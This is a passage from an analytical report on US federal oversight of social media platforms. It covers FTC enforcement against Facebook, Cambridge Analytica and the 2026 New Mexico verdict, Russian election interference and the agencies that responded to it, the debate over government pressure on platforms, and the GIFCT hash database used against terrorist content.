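The shortage of staff lasted longer. In 2019 the chairman, Joe Simons, told Congress that about 40 of the FTC's employees worked full-time on privacy and data security. The British data-protection regulator had about 500 employees and the Irish one about 110. The whole FTC had some 1,100 people, down from more than 1,700 around 1980. Its budget was roughly $310 million, about as much as Facebook took in every two days in 2018.

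### Facebook's first order and the assessors

The FTC announced a settlement with Facebook in November 2011 and made it final in August 2012. It had accused the company of eight kinds of deceptive or unfair conduct, including making some users' friend lists public after those users had chosen to hide them.

One of the charges described the method that Cambridge Analytica would later use to collect data. Users could limit a post or profile detail to "Friends Only", but if one of those friends installed an outside developer's app, the app could collect that information too. The FTC therefore knew about this method more than two years before its best-known misuse.

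Facebook paid no fine because this was a first offence. The order barred it from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information and required a privacy programme, as Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty* summarises. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed, but it did not have to stop giving apps data about users' friends. An independent professional would assess the privacy programme and report on it every two years for 20 years.

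Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed on data about tens of millions of its users, and it did not tell those users.

In an assessment under the 2012 order, Facebook described its own controls and the assessor tested whether they existed and operated as described. The assessor could therefore miss a large gap if the controls were never designed to follow data after it left the company. The lawyer Megan Gray criticised this arrangement in 2018, pointing out that such assessments could rest heavily on management's assertions.

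### From a personality quiz to 87 million profiles

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, offered people a personality test through a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's system at the time also let the app collect data on their friends, including birthdays, locations and the pages they had liked, if the friends' settings allowed it. Facebook estimated that the app collected data from up to 87 million profiles, or roughly 320 for each person who installed the app.

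Kogan's company broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict people's personalities from their likes and aim political advertisements at them. There is little evidence that this changed any votes. Kogan's company got the data without hacking, through a channel that Facebook had built and made available to many other developers.

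Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would close the channel, but existing apps kept their access for another year. *The Guardian* reported on the harvesting in December 2015. Facebook then asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. Although Facebook was under an FTC order throughout this period, the agency did not confirm that it was investigating until March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee had told the story to newspapers.

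### What $5 billion changed

In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. The penalty was possible only because that order existed. The charges covered more than Cambridge Analytica. Four months after the order became final, for example, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page that warned users about their friends' apps, but kept sharing users' data with those apps. The penalty was nearly 20 times the largest that any company had paid over privacy or data security, according to Hunton's *Update FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* (2019).

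The settlement, which a federal judge approved in 2020, required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of new products before launch. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and could face criminal penalties if he lied. To address the weakness in the old assessments, the new order required assessors to do their own testing rather than rely mainly on what management told them.

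The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, the two Democrats, objected that Facebook could still collect as much data as before and use it to target advertisements. They thought the fine would not change the company's incentives. Both also opposed the legal release, which protected Facebook and its executives from FTC claims that the agency had not fully investigated. Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

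The majority replied that a lawsuit would have taken years and probably won less. That is plausible for the money, since the fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The argument is weaker as a defense of the release, because the FTC gave up claims without knowing what they were worth.

Authority over the order remains unsettled. The FTC moved to tighten the terms in 2023, and Meta fought the attempt. *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement.

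### What a New Mexico jury did with the same facts

The Cambridge Analytica affair returned to court in September 2026. New Mexico's attorney general had sued in 2021 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which, like Section 5, prohibits deceiving consumers. The case survived an attempt to end it early. Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by Facebook users, then argued that the deal would also end New Mexico's claims (Rosenblatt, 2023, *Meta says its $725 million lawsuit settlement ends Cambridge Analytica scandal*).

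On 25 September 2026, after a two-week trial in Santa Fe, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders had been misleading. They also found that the company had misled the public about its investigations of other app developers, according to KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*. A former employee had told jurors that executives' anger over the cost had weakened those investigations, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

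Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion on 21 October. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) describes his reasons, which included the kinds of failures the FTC's assessors might have looked for. Facebook had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. It had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but then notified them about two apps out of thousands. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed letting users adjust their settings when a privacy change came in, "but obviously don't encourage it."

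The penalty is so large because the jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who could have seen them, which produced 43,899,725 violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, or nearly $219.5 billion in all. Mathew thought the maximum was justified but reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

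The penalty may well shrink. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said in CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that its weakest point was counting violations without proof that any particular person saw or relied on a statement. The total supports his point, because it implies an average audience of about 1.7 million people per statement in a state that had 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. Meta calls the case a tax on speech and expects to win on appeal, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Interest accrues in the meantime at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Mathew has yet to decide whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

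| Who brought the claim | Amount | Why Meta owed money |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | $5 billion | It had broken the 2012 order. |
| Facebook users, settled in 2022 | $725 million | It settled a class action. |
| 46 states and two territories, 2026 | $459 million | It settled their claims, alongside a larger deal on child safety. |
| New Mexico, 2026 | $25 billion, which Meta intends to contest | State law allows penalties for a first wilful violation. |

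New Mexico, in the last row, could seek a penalty without an earlier order or a special rule, which the FTC could not do. Even if an appeals court cut the award to the $3.45 billion that Meta proposed, a state of about two million people would have won an amount equal to more than two-thirds of the federal fine. But the verdict came more than a decade after the data left Facebook, so the power to punish first offences does not guarantee a quick response.

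### Forty-five months to describe the industry

The FTC can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The FTC Act authorises it to investigate the "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management" of most businesses (FTC memo, 2025), and Section 6(b) lets it order them to answer written questions. On 14 December 2020 it sent such orders to nine companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and gave them 45 days to reply. It asked what data they collected, how they used it for advertising and ranking, and how their practices affected children and teenagers.

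The FTC published its staff report on 19 September 2024, 45 months after sending the orders. Facebook had once grown ninefold in slightly less time. The companies' answers mostly described practices from 2019 and 2020, and Twitter had changed owners and names by 2024.

The report was still useful. FTC staff found that companies collected huge amounts of data, including data about people who did not use their services, and that some could keep it indefinitely. Several did not delete all of a user's data when asked. Some claimed to have no child users because they did not allow children to open accounts, which staff considered wilful blindness. But the report only described these practices and made recommendations, chiefly that Congress pass a privacy law. It did not require any company to change.

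Using this power does not have to take that long. In December 2012, the FTC sent similar orders to nine data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and it published its report 17 months later, in May 2014.

### The antitrust case

The FTC's other mission is to protect competition. Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 gave the agency an opportunity to act while Facebook was still growing, but it reviewed both deals and let them proceed. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had illegally maintained a monopoly by buying the companies that threatened it.

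Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He found that Meta did not hold a monopoly, because by then it was competing with TikTok and YouTube for the same users' time. He also noted that the FTC had reviewed the two purchases when they happened (PC Gamer, *US FTC will appeal 2025 antitrust ruling that resolved in Meta's favour*, 2026). The agency appealed in January 2026. It argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, instead of when the case reached trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). It was still pursuing the appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

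The FTC may be right about the law, but it partly caused the timing problem. It waited eight years after the Instagram deal to sue, and TikTok grew during the litigation. A victory also would not have made any agency responsible for the platforms' risks. A separate Instagram might have competed by offering better privacy or by trying harder to capture teenagers' attention.

### Who the commissioners answer to

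Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. It allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Slaughter, one of the two commissioners who had dissented from the Facebook settlement, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued to challenge the firing.

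The Supreme Court voted six to three in June 2026 to uphold the firing, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Roberts wrote for the majority that officials who exercise the president's power are accountable only if the president can remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, calling the decision "grievously wrong". She thought it would let presidents defy the laws they are supposed to carry out.

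The ruling both strengthens and weakens answerability. It makes the president more clearly responsible for what the FTC does or fails to do about platforms, but it also effectively ends the requirement that the commission include both parties, as Texas Public Radio noted. Chopra and Slaughter's dissents gave the public an inside account of what the FTC had conceded to Facebook in 2019. A commission made up only of the president's allies is less likely to publish such an account. Commissioners may also be slower to pursue a company whose chief executive is on good terms with the White House.

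### Did the FTC use the powers it had?

The agency's defenders say that it did what it could and that Congress did not give it the power to do more. The record supports much of this. In 2000, a majority of the commission asked Congress for a law on online privacy, and the FTC repeated the request in 2012. Congress passed no general privacy law. It also left the slow rulemaking procedure in place, and the FTC had learned from the 1980 Act that Congress might restrict its authority if it was too ambitious about children. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Why the FTC Is Powerless When It Comes to Competition Rulemaking* (2021), Congress meant the agency to investigate broadly and determine violations case by case. By that standard, an order in 2012 and a record fine in 2019 seem to be what Congress intended.

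The defence is less convincing on information. The FTC could legally have sent Facebook in 2012 the kind of questions it sent in 2020. It had described the friends' apps channel in its own complaint, and it could have followed up on what developers were taking through it. It could also have asked harder questions about the assessments it received, or opened an investigation when *The Guardian* published its story in 2015. Limited staff explains some of this, since the FTC had about 40 people working on privacy for the entire economy. But that was all the more reason to look first at the largest company already under its order.

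With more money and the power to fine first offences, the FTC would have been reasonably well equipped to handle one risk, that platforms deceive people about their data. It would still have had no duty to stop a foreign government from posing as American voters, or a terrorist group from recruiting on YouTube, because neither is a trade practice of the platform.

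## Election interference and the agencies that shared it

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company in St Petersburg, paid people to pose as Americans online. In 2014 it sent two employees to the United States to gather intelligence, and during the 2016 election it promoted Donald Trump and attacked Hillary Clinton. The fullest official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose volume on social media came out in October 2019. The committee, which had a Republican chairman, concluded that the IRA had acted at the Kremlin's direction.

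The IRA spent only about $100,000 on advertisements over two years, although early press coverage concentrated on them. Its operations cost roughly $1.25 million a month. Most of what it published was free to post: some 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, many of them in Russian. Race was its most common subject, and it targeted African Americans more than any other group. In May 2016 it used two of its Facebook pages, "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America", to call opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston at the same hour, and spent $200 promoting them.

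Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with IRA material on its main service between 2015 and 2017. The estimate counts people who could have seen at least one post, so it is weak evidence of how much attention they paid. Facebook's estimate for Instagram was 20 million, which researchers advising the committee thought was too low. IRA posts on Instagram had drawn 187 million likes, comments and other reactions, compared with 76 million on Facebook.

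### What the government knew in 2016

Journalists described the IRA well before most officials took an interest in it. *The Guardian* and *The New York Times Magazine* published investigations in the spring and early summer of 2015. The FBI did not look at Russian activity on Twitter until October 2016, when it asked a contractor to study a network of 13 pro-Russian accounts. The committee found no sign that anyone passed the results to Twitter before the election.

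Facebook had more contact with the FBI, although Facebook had to initiate it. In January 2017 the intelligence agencies published their main assessment of Russian interference, which mentioned the IRA only in passing. Facebook's own paper on the subject, published in April, missed the IRA's network altogether. In September 2017, ten months after the vote, the company announced that it had found about 470 IRA accounts and pages.

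The committee called the FBI's reliance on a contractor "troubling". The agencies' more basic problem was that only the companies could see which accounts shared a computer, a phone number or a payment method. No law required the companies to look for foreign networks or to report what they found. Even the committee, which could issue subpoenas, relied largely on the companies to identify Russian accounts.

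### How the agencies divided the work

The government responded by giving parts of the problem to different bodies. Russian military intelligence had also probed election systems in all 50 states and compromised some in Illinois, according to Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security therefore designated election systems as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, in January 2017.

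| Body | Its part of the work | Its power over platforms |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017 | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned platforms about them | Could get account data with a warrant or subpoena |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 2018 | Helped states protect voting systems and corrected false rumours about voting | None |
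| Election Security Group of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, 2018 | Gathered intelligence on foreign operators and disrupted them overseas | None |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC), 1975 | Enforced rules on who may pay for political advertising and what they must disclose | Could seek fines from advertisers, but had no general authority over platforms |
| State Department's Global Engagement Center, 2016 | Countered foreign propaganda abroad | None |
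| Foreign Malign Influence Center, 2022 | Brought together the intelligence agencies' analysis | None |

The FBI came closest to owning the risk, since it had a mandate to investigate and legal tools to get information. But that mandate applied only when a foreign government was involved. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the committee in 2018 that "a lot more" of the inauthentic activity her company removed was domestic. Americans who ran the same kind of fake network usually fell outside the responsibility of every agency in the table.

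Political advertising had the oldest rules, but they were poorly suited to the IRA's advertisements. Federal law bans foreigners from spending money to influence US elections. But in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court read the ban as allowing foreigners to run issue advertisements that do not urge a vote for or against a candidate. Only 77 of the 1,519 IRA advertisements that Facebook users saw before the election mentioned Clinton or Trump. So the FEC would have had no clear case against most of them, even if it had known who bought them.

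The Honest Ads Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2017, would have extended the disclosure rules for television and radio to online advertising and made large platforms keep public files of political advertisements. Congress did not pass it. Facebook and Google set up their own searchable archives in 2018, and in 2022 the FEC updated its rules on the "paid for by" notices that some online advertisements must carry.

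### Peace Data: from a tip to a takedown

In 2020 people linked to the IRA ran Peace Data, a website that looked like a small left-wing news outlet. They gave its editors invented names and computer-generated faces, and hired real freelance journalists who did not know who was paying them. The arrangement built since 2016 dealt with it in three steps:

1. The FBI learned about the website and told Facebook and Twitter.
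2. Facebook searched its own records for connected accounts. It found 13 accounts and two pages, with about 14,000 followers between them.
3. Facebook removed them for breaking its rules on fake accounts and announced this on 1 September 2020. Twitter suspended five accounts.

This was an improvement on 2016, when the IRA's Facebook pages had gathered 3.3 million followers before Facebook noticed. Information had also begun to reach smaller platforms. In 2018, after a warning from law enforcement, the blogging site Tumblr found 112 accounts that it tied to a foreign influence operation.

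The FBI gave Facebook a reason to investigate, but Facebook decided what to do under its own rules. An FBI agent later testified that platforms took down only about half of the election material the bureau referred to them. The FBI could not simply order the rest removed, even when a foreigner had written it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda.

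### Did it change votes?

The best direct evidence on the Russian campaign comes from a study of Twitter users, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It used a panel of 1,496 Americans whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed three times between April and October 2016 and contacted again after the vote. Respondents had shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect posts from everyone the respondents followed and count how many came from Russian accounts. The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views or their votes.

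One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans, who mostly favoured Trump already, had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

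The top of that interval, a 0.78-point rise, is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Even if every affected voter had switched from Clinton to Trump, which counts twice in the margin, a rise of that size among a fifth of voters would have moved the result by only about a third of a point. Trump also needed to win other states by wider margins.

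Eady and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. It measured posts that people could have seen, not posts they read, and it was not an experiment. It did not cover Facebook or Instagram, or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by persuading Americans that it had worked, thereby weakening trust in elections.

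Four years later, Meta and outside academics ran experiments on the platforms. The experiments bear on the wider claim that social media sways elections, though they did not test foreign interference. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the others $25 to do so for one week.

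Leaving Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook knew less about the news, but may have become slightly better at recognising false stories. Two of the results are less reassuring than "close to zero" suggests:

- Leaving Facebook reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.031 standard deviations. That is tiny, but it equals about a year and a half of the average growth in such hostility since 1978. The effect did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.
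- Leaving Facebook may have cut Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by 1.16 points. This result also just missed the threshold. If it was real, it was large enough to matter in a close state.

Other teams in the same project changed what people saw instead of paying them to leave. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reported that showing 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from politically similar sources had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), users who saw posts in chronological order spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they did not become less polarised.

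Political advertising seems to have had small effects too. According to a Cato Institute research brief, Facebook and Instagram advertising in 2020 gained a party at most 30 net votes for every $1,000 it spent. At that rate, the IRA's $100,000 would have gained at most 3,000 votes across the country. More than half of the views of its advertisements also came after election day.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook, or a few Russian posts, can change the minds of large numbers of voters. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, because someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and follows news media that respond to it. An average can also obscure effects on a small group. A few thousand people stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and a platform could have helped to organise them without shifting average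 opinion.

The experiments also had mixed results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed people's feelings about the other party. That team worked without a platform's help, whereas the academics in the 2020 project needed Meta's cooperation, although Meta could not block their results. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, told Iyer's outlet that the studies were rigorous but that Meta had "set the agenda". No federal agency was responsible for running such experiments, and none could have required Meta to take part.

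### When does a warning become censorship?

In the 2020 election CISA corrected rumours on its own website. It also forwarded to the platforms some of the posts that state and local officials had reported for giving false information about voting, a practice it called "switchboarding". Many of those posts came from Americans. Critics argued that platforms do not treat a message from a government agency as an ordinary complaint, especially when Congress is threatening to regulate them.

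The conflict became much more public in April 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department said the board would coordinate the department's existing work, protect free speech, and have no power to remove posts. But the name suggested otherwise, and the department explained little at the launch. Opponents compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department paused the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

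Those who alleged censorship accused officials of much more than choosing a bad name. In June 2023 Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of CISA*, which accused the agency of working with platforms and researchers to censor Americans. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. At the Senate's March 2026 hearing on Section 230, Ted Cruz said the Biden administration had used CISA "to bully Big Tech, to censor lawful speech", according to Lima-Strong. He planned a bill, the JAWBONE Act, to stop agencies from pressuring platforms.

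Some evidence supports the claim that the government was running the platforms' moderation. Zuckerberg wrote to the House committee in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire, and that this pressure was wrong. He also regretted that Facebook had limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter in October 2020, after the FBI had warned it about a possible Russian operation. The story was not Russian disinformation. But platforms often declined agencies' requests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the government was in control.

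In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court had a chance to say when government persuasion becomes coercion. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials, and in July 2023 a judge in Louisiana barred several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that the White House, the FBI and others had probably violated the First Amendment.

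The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had acted unconstitutionally. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials caused particular posts to be removed. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting similar posts before much of the contact with officials. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff had proved enough to have standing and that the pressure was "blatantly unconstitutional".

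The ruling left agencies free to talk to platforms but gave them no rule for doing so safely. The lawsuit had already interrupted some of this contact. According to a statement Meta made in November 2023, the federal government stopped sharing information with it about foreign election interference that July, when the judge issued his order. Congress could have written a law that let agencies warn platforms about fake foreign accounts, restricted requests to delete Americans' opinions, and required agencies to disclose both. Because it did not, a dispute mostly about Americans' speech could also disrupt the FBI's work on foreign networks.

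### The closures of 2024 and 2025

The units in the table closed or shrank within about eight months:

- The Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, after Republicans in Congress blocked the renewal of its authority. The State Department closed the small office that replaced it in April 2025.
- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, citing "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "further weaponization".
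- CISA put staff who had worked on disinformation on leave that month. The administration also ended funding for the centre through which election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks, which Salon credits with helping to protect the 2024 election.
- Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she was closing the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moving its core work elsewhere in her office.

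The FEC stayed open but lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, when it was down to three of its six commissioners. It needs four to open investigations or issue rules.

The closures went beyond the complaint that agencies were using these units to censor Americans. Closing them would be a reasonable response if that were true, but the centre that shared cyber warnings protected computers, and much of the FBI task force's work concerned foreign spies. The administration could have banned contact about Americans' posts and kept the units' other work.

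### Who was watching in November 2026

The intelligence agencies kept the role of election threats executive, which Gabbard gave jointly to two intelligence officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, in May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *ODNI Names Dave Mastro, James Cangialosi to Election Threats Executive Role*). They were to coordinate the agencies' assessments of foreign interference and communicate the findings. Congress therefore still had named officials who answered to it on election threats, but they had no authority over platforms.

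The Election Security Group's status was less clear. It had run operations against Iranian hackers in 2020 and Russian propaganda companies in 2024. In April 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators he did not know whether anyone had set up the group for the midterms. The NSA said only that it had chosen an election lead (Lyngaas, 2026, *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections*).

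CISA had lost about a third of its staff. Ryan Macias, an election-security expert who has consulted for the agency, told ProPublica for *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* that CISA was "literally nonexistent" on elections from 2025 until mid-September 2026. The agency published a plan on 24 September, less than six weeks before the midterms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026), the plan covered cyber and physical threats, such as break-ins to voter registration databases.

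Foreign governments were still interested in influencing US elections. In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described Russian disinformation and more narrowly targeted Chinese efforts. They also said their access to intelligence had improved under Jay Clayton, who by then led the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But state officials and companies said cooperation with the federal government had weakened while AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

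Domestic political ads made with AI had even less federal supervision. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a rule about them. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used, but the ban mainly covers campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent. The Federal Communications Commission has clear authority over the telephone network, so it could act faster there, but it had no comparable power over recordings posted on Facebook. In 2024 it fined a political consultant $6 million, eight months after he sent New Hampshire voters robocalls in a fake version of Joe Biden's voice.

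By the end of 2025, more than half the states had passed their own laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's voice or image. California went furthest and required large platforms to block or label some of these deepfakes. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down the California law because it conflicted with Section 230.

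## Extremist and terrorist content

Congress gave federal agencies a clearer duty to prevent terrorism than to prevent any other harm linked with social media. The FBI already investigated terrorist crimes, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). But these agencies' duty concerns people who plan or commit violence. Most of what an extremist reads before that point is legal to write and for a platform to recommend.

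Payton Gendron, who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, had absorbed the "Great Replacement" theory online. It holds that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants. The First Amendment generally protects posts that promote the theory, so the government cannot ban them. If Gendron had posted the name of the supermarket and a date, the FBI could have treated that as evidence of a plot, but no agency could have told a platform to stop recommending the theory to an 18-year-old.

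The law is stricter about foreign groups than about American ones. Once the State Department designates a foreign organisation as terrorist, knowingly helping it is a crime, and that can include producing propaganda under its direction. Congress has not created a similar list of American groups or made domestic violent extremism a crime in itself, so prosecutors rely on laws about weapons, threats and hate crimes.

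### Three agencies and a portal

GAO's *Countering Violent Extremism* (2024) describes how the agencies divided the work as of that January. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

| Body | What it covered | Its limits online |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigated foreign and domestic terrorism | Could collect posts connected to a crime or a national security threat, but could not investigate people solely for protected speech |
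| DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Analysed threats and shared its findings with states, cities and companies | Could read public posts, but could not interact with users or enter groups that required a password |
| NCTC | Brought together intelligence on international terrorism | Left domestic threats to the others unless they had a foreign link, as Congress had directed |

These limits exist for good reason, since the FBI spied on Martin Luther King and other civil-rights leaders in the 1960s. But they also meant that federal agencies dealt with extremists individually, while platforms could connect thousands of them to one another.

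The Boogaloo movement, whose followers expect a second American civil war, grew on Facebook in 2020. Some of the experts GAO interviewed attributed part of that growth to Facebook's recommendations of Boogaloo groups. In May 2020 a follower shot and killed a guard at a federal courthouse in Oakland. Prosecutors could pursue the killer, who is now serving 41 years, but Facebook made the decision to remove the groups.

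The FBI and DHS talked to the companies, but GAO found that neither agency had a strategy for choosing which companies to talk to, or goals for those talks. The FBI had a manager for relations with social media firms, and four of the five companies GAO interviewed said they reported possible domestic threats to the FBI. DHS's intelligence office had given about six briefings to social media and gaming companies since March 2021.

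Officials in the DHS office believed they were sharing intelligence assessments with the companies through an online portal, but the staff who ran the portal told GAO that no social media or gaming company had access to it.

The FBI and DHS both accepted GAO's recommendations. The FBI set out a strategy in September 2024 and DHS finished its own in February 2025, so GAO has marked both recommendations as implemented. The strategies fix a management problem but give neither agency any authority over what content platforms recommend.

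### How the industry's shared database works

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its main tool is a database of hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of images, videos and other files. It works as follows:

1. A member company finds a file, such as a video of an execution, and decides that it fits the database's definition of terrorist content.
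2. The company's software calculates a hash. For an image, the first steps are to convert it to black and white and resize it, according to New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*. The software then turns the pattern of light and dark into numbers.
3. The company adds the hash to the database. The video itself stays where it is, and nobody can easily rebuild it from the hash.
4. Other members calculate hashes for files on their own services and compare them with the database.
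5. If two hashes match, each company decides what to do under its own rules, as GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) explains.

GIFCT says the database holds two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash also finds near copies. PDQ, a perceptual method that Facebook released in 2019, describes an image with 256 ones and zeros, and its designers suggest counting two images as a match if about 31 or fewer of those digits differ. At that threshold, the software would still catch an image if adding a small logo changed 12 digits, but would miss it if cropping and mirroring changed 90.

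A hash also carries no information about meaning. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, points out that the method compares images, not the things they depict, so two very different pictures of the same scene will not match. A news report and a piece of propaganda that use the same footage may well match, and a person then has to tell them apart.

Sharing hashes was sensible for rival companies, and a small company could benefit from a large one's work. However, one company told GAO that checking video against the database can be very expensive.

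### Christchurch and Buffalo

On 15 March 2019, a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The database could not identify the live video because it can only match content that has already been hashed. Facebook's own detection software also missed it. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

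Hash matching worked better on the copies, but people kept altering them or filming them from a screen. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000, or one in five, were posted before Facebook removed them. Facebook eventually shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions with other companies.

Christchurch also exposed a gap in what the database covered. Its usual criteria relied on the United Nations' list of terrorist organisations, which consists largely of Islamist groups and would not include a lone white supremacist. GIFCT reported that a human rights assessment it commissioned found a widespread view among those consulted that the database focused disproportionately on Islamist material. After the attack, GIFCT adopted a protocol under which members share hashes of an attacker's own footage,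 whatever the attacker's ideology.

Three years later, Gendron broadcast the Buffalo attack on Twitch, Amazon's live-video service. Twitch said it cut off the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, far faster than Facebook had. But one of the few viewers had recorded it. A copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before the site removed it, and people posted links to it on Facebook and Twitter. A video's hash can't be used to detect links to the video. In its reports for 2022, GIFCT said it had done the technical work to add hashes of web addresses and had added hashes of attackers' manifestos.

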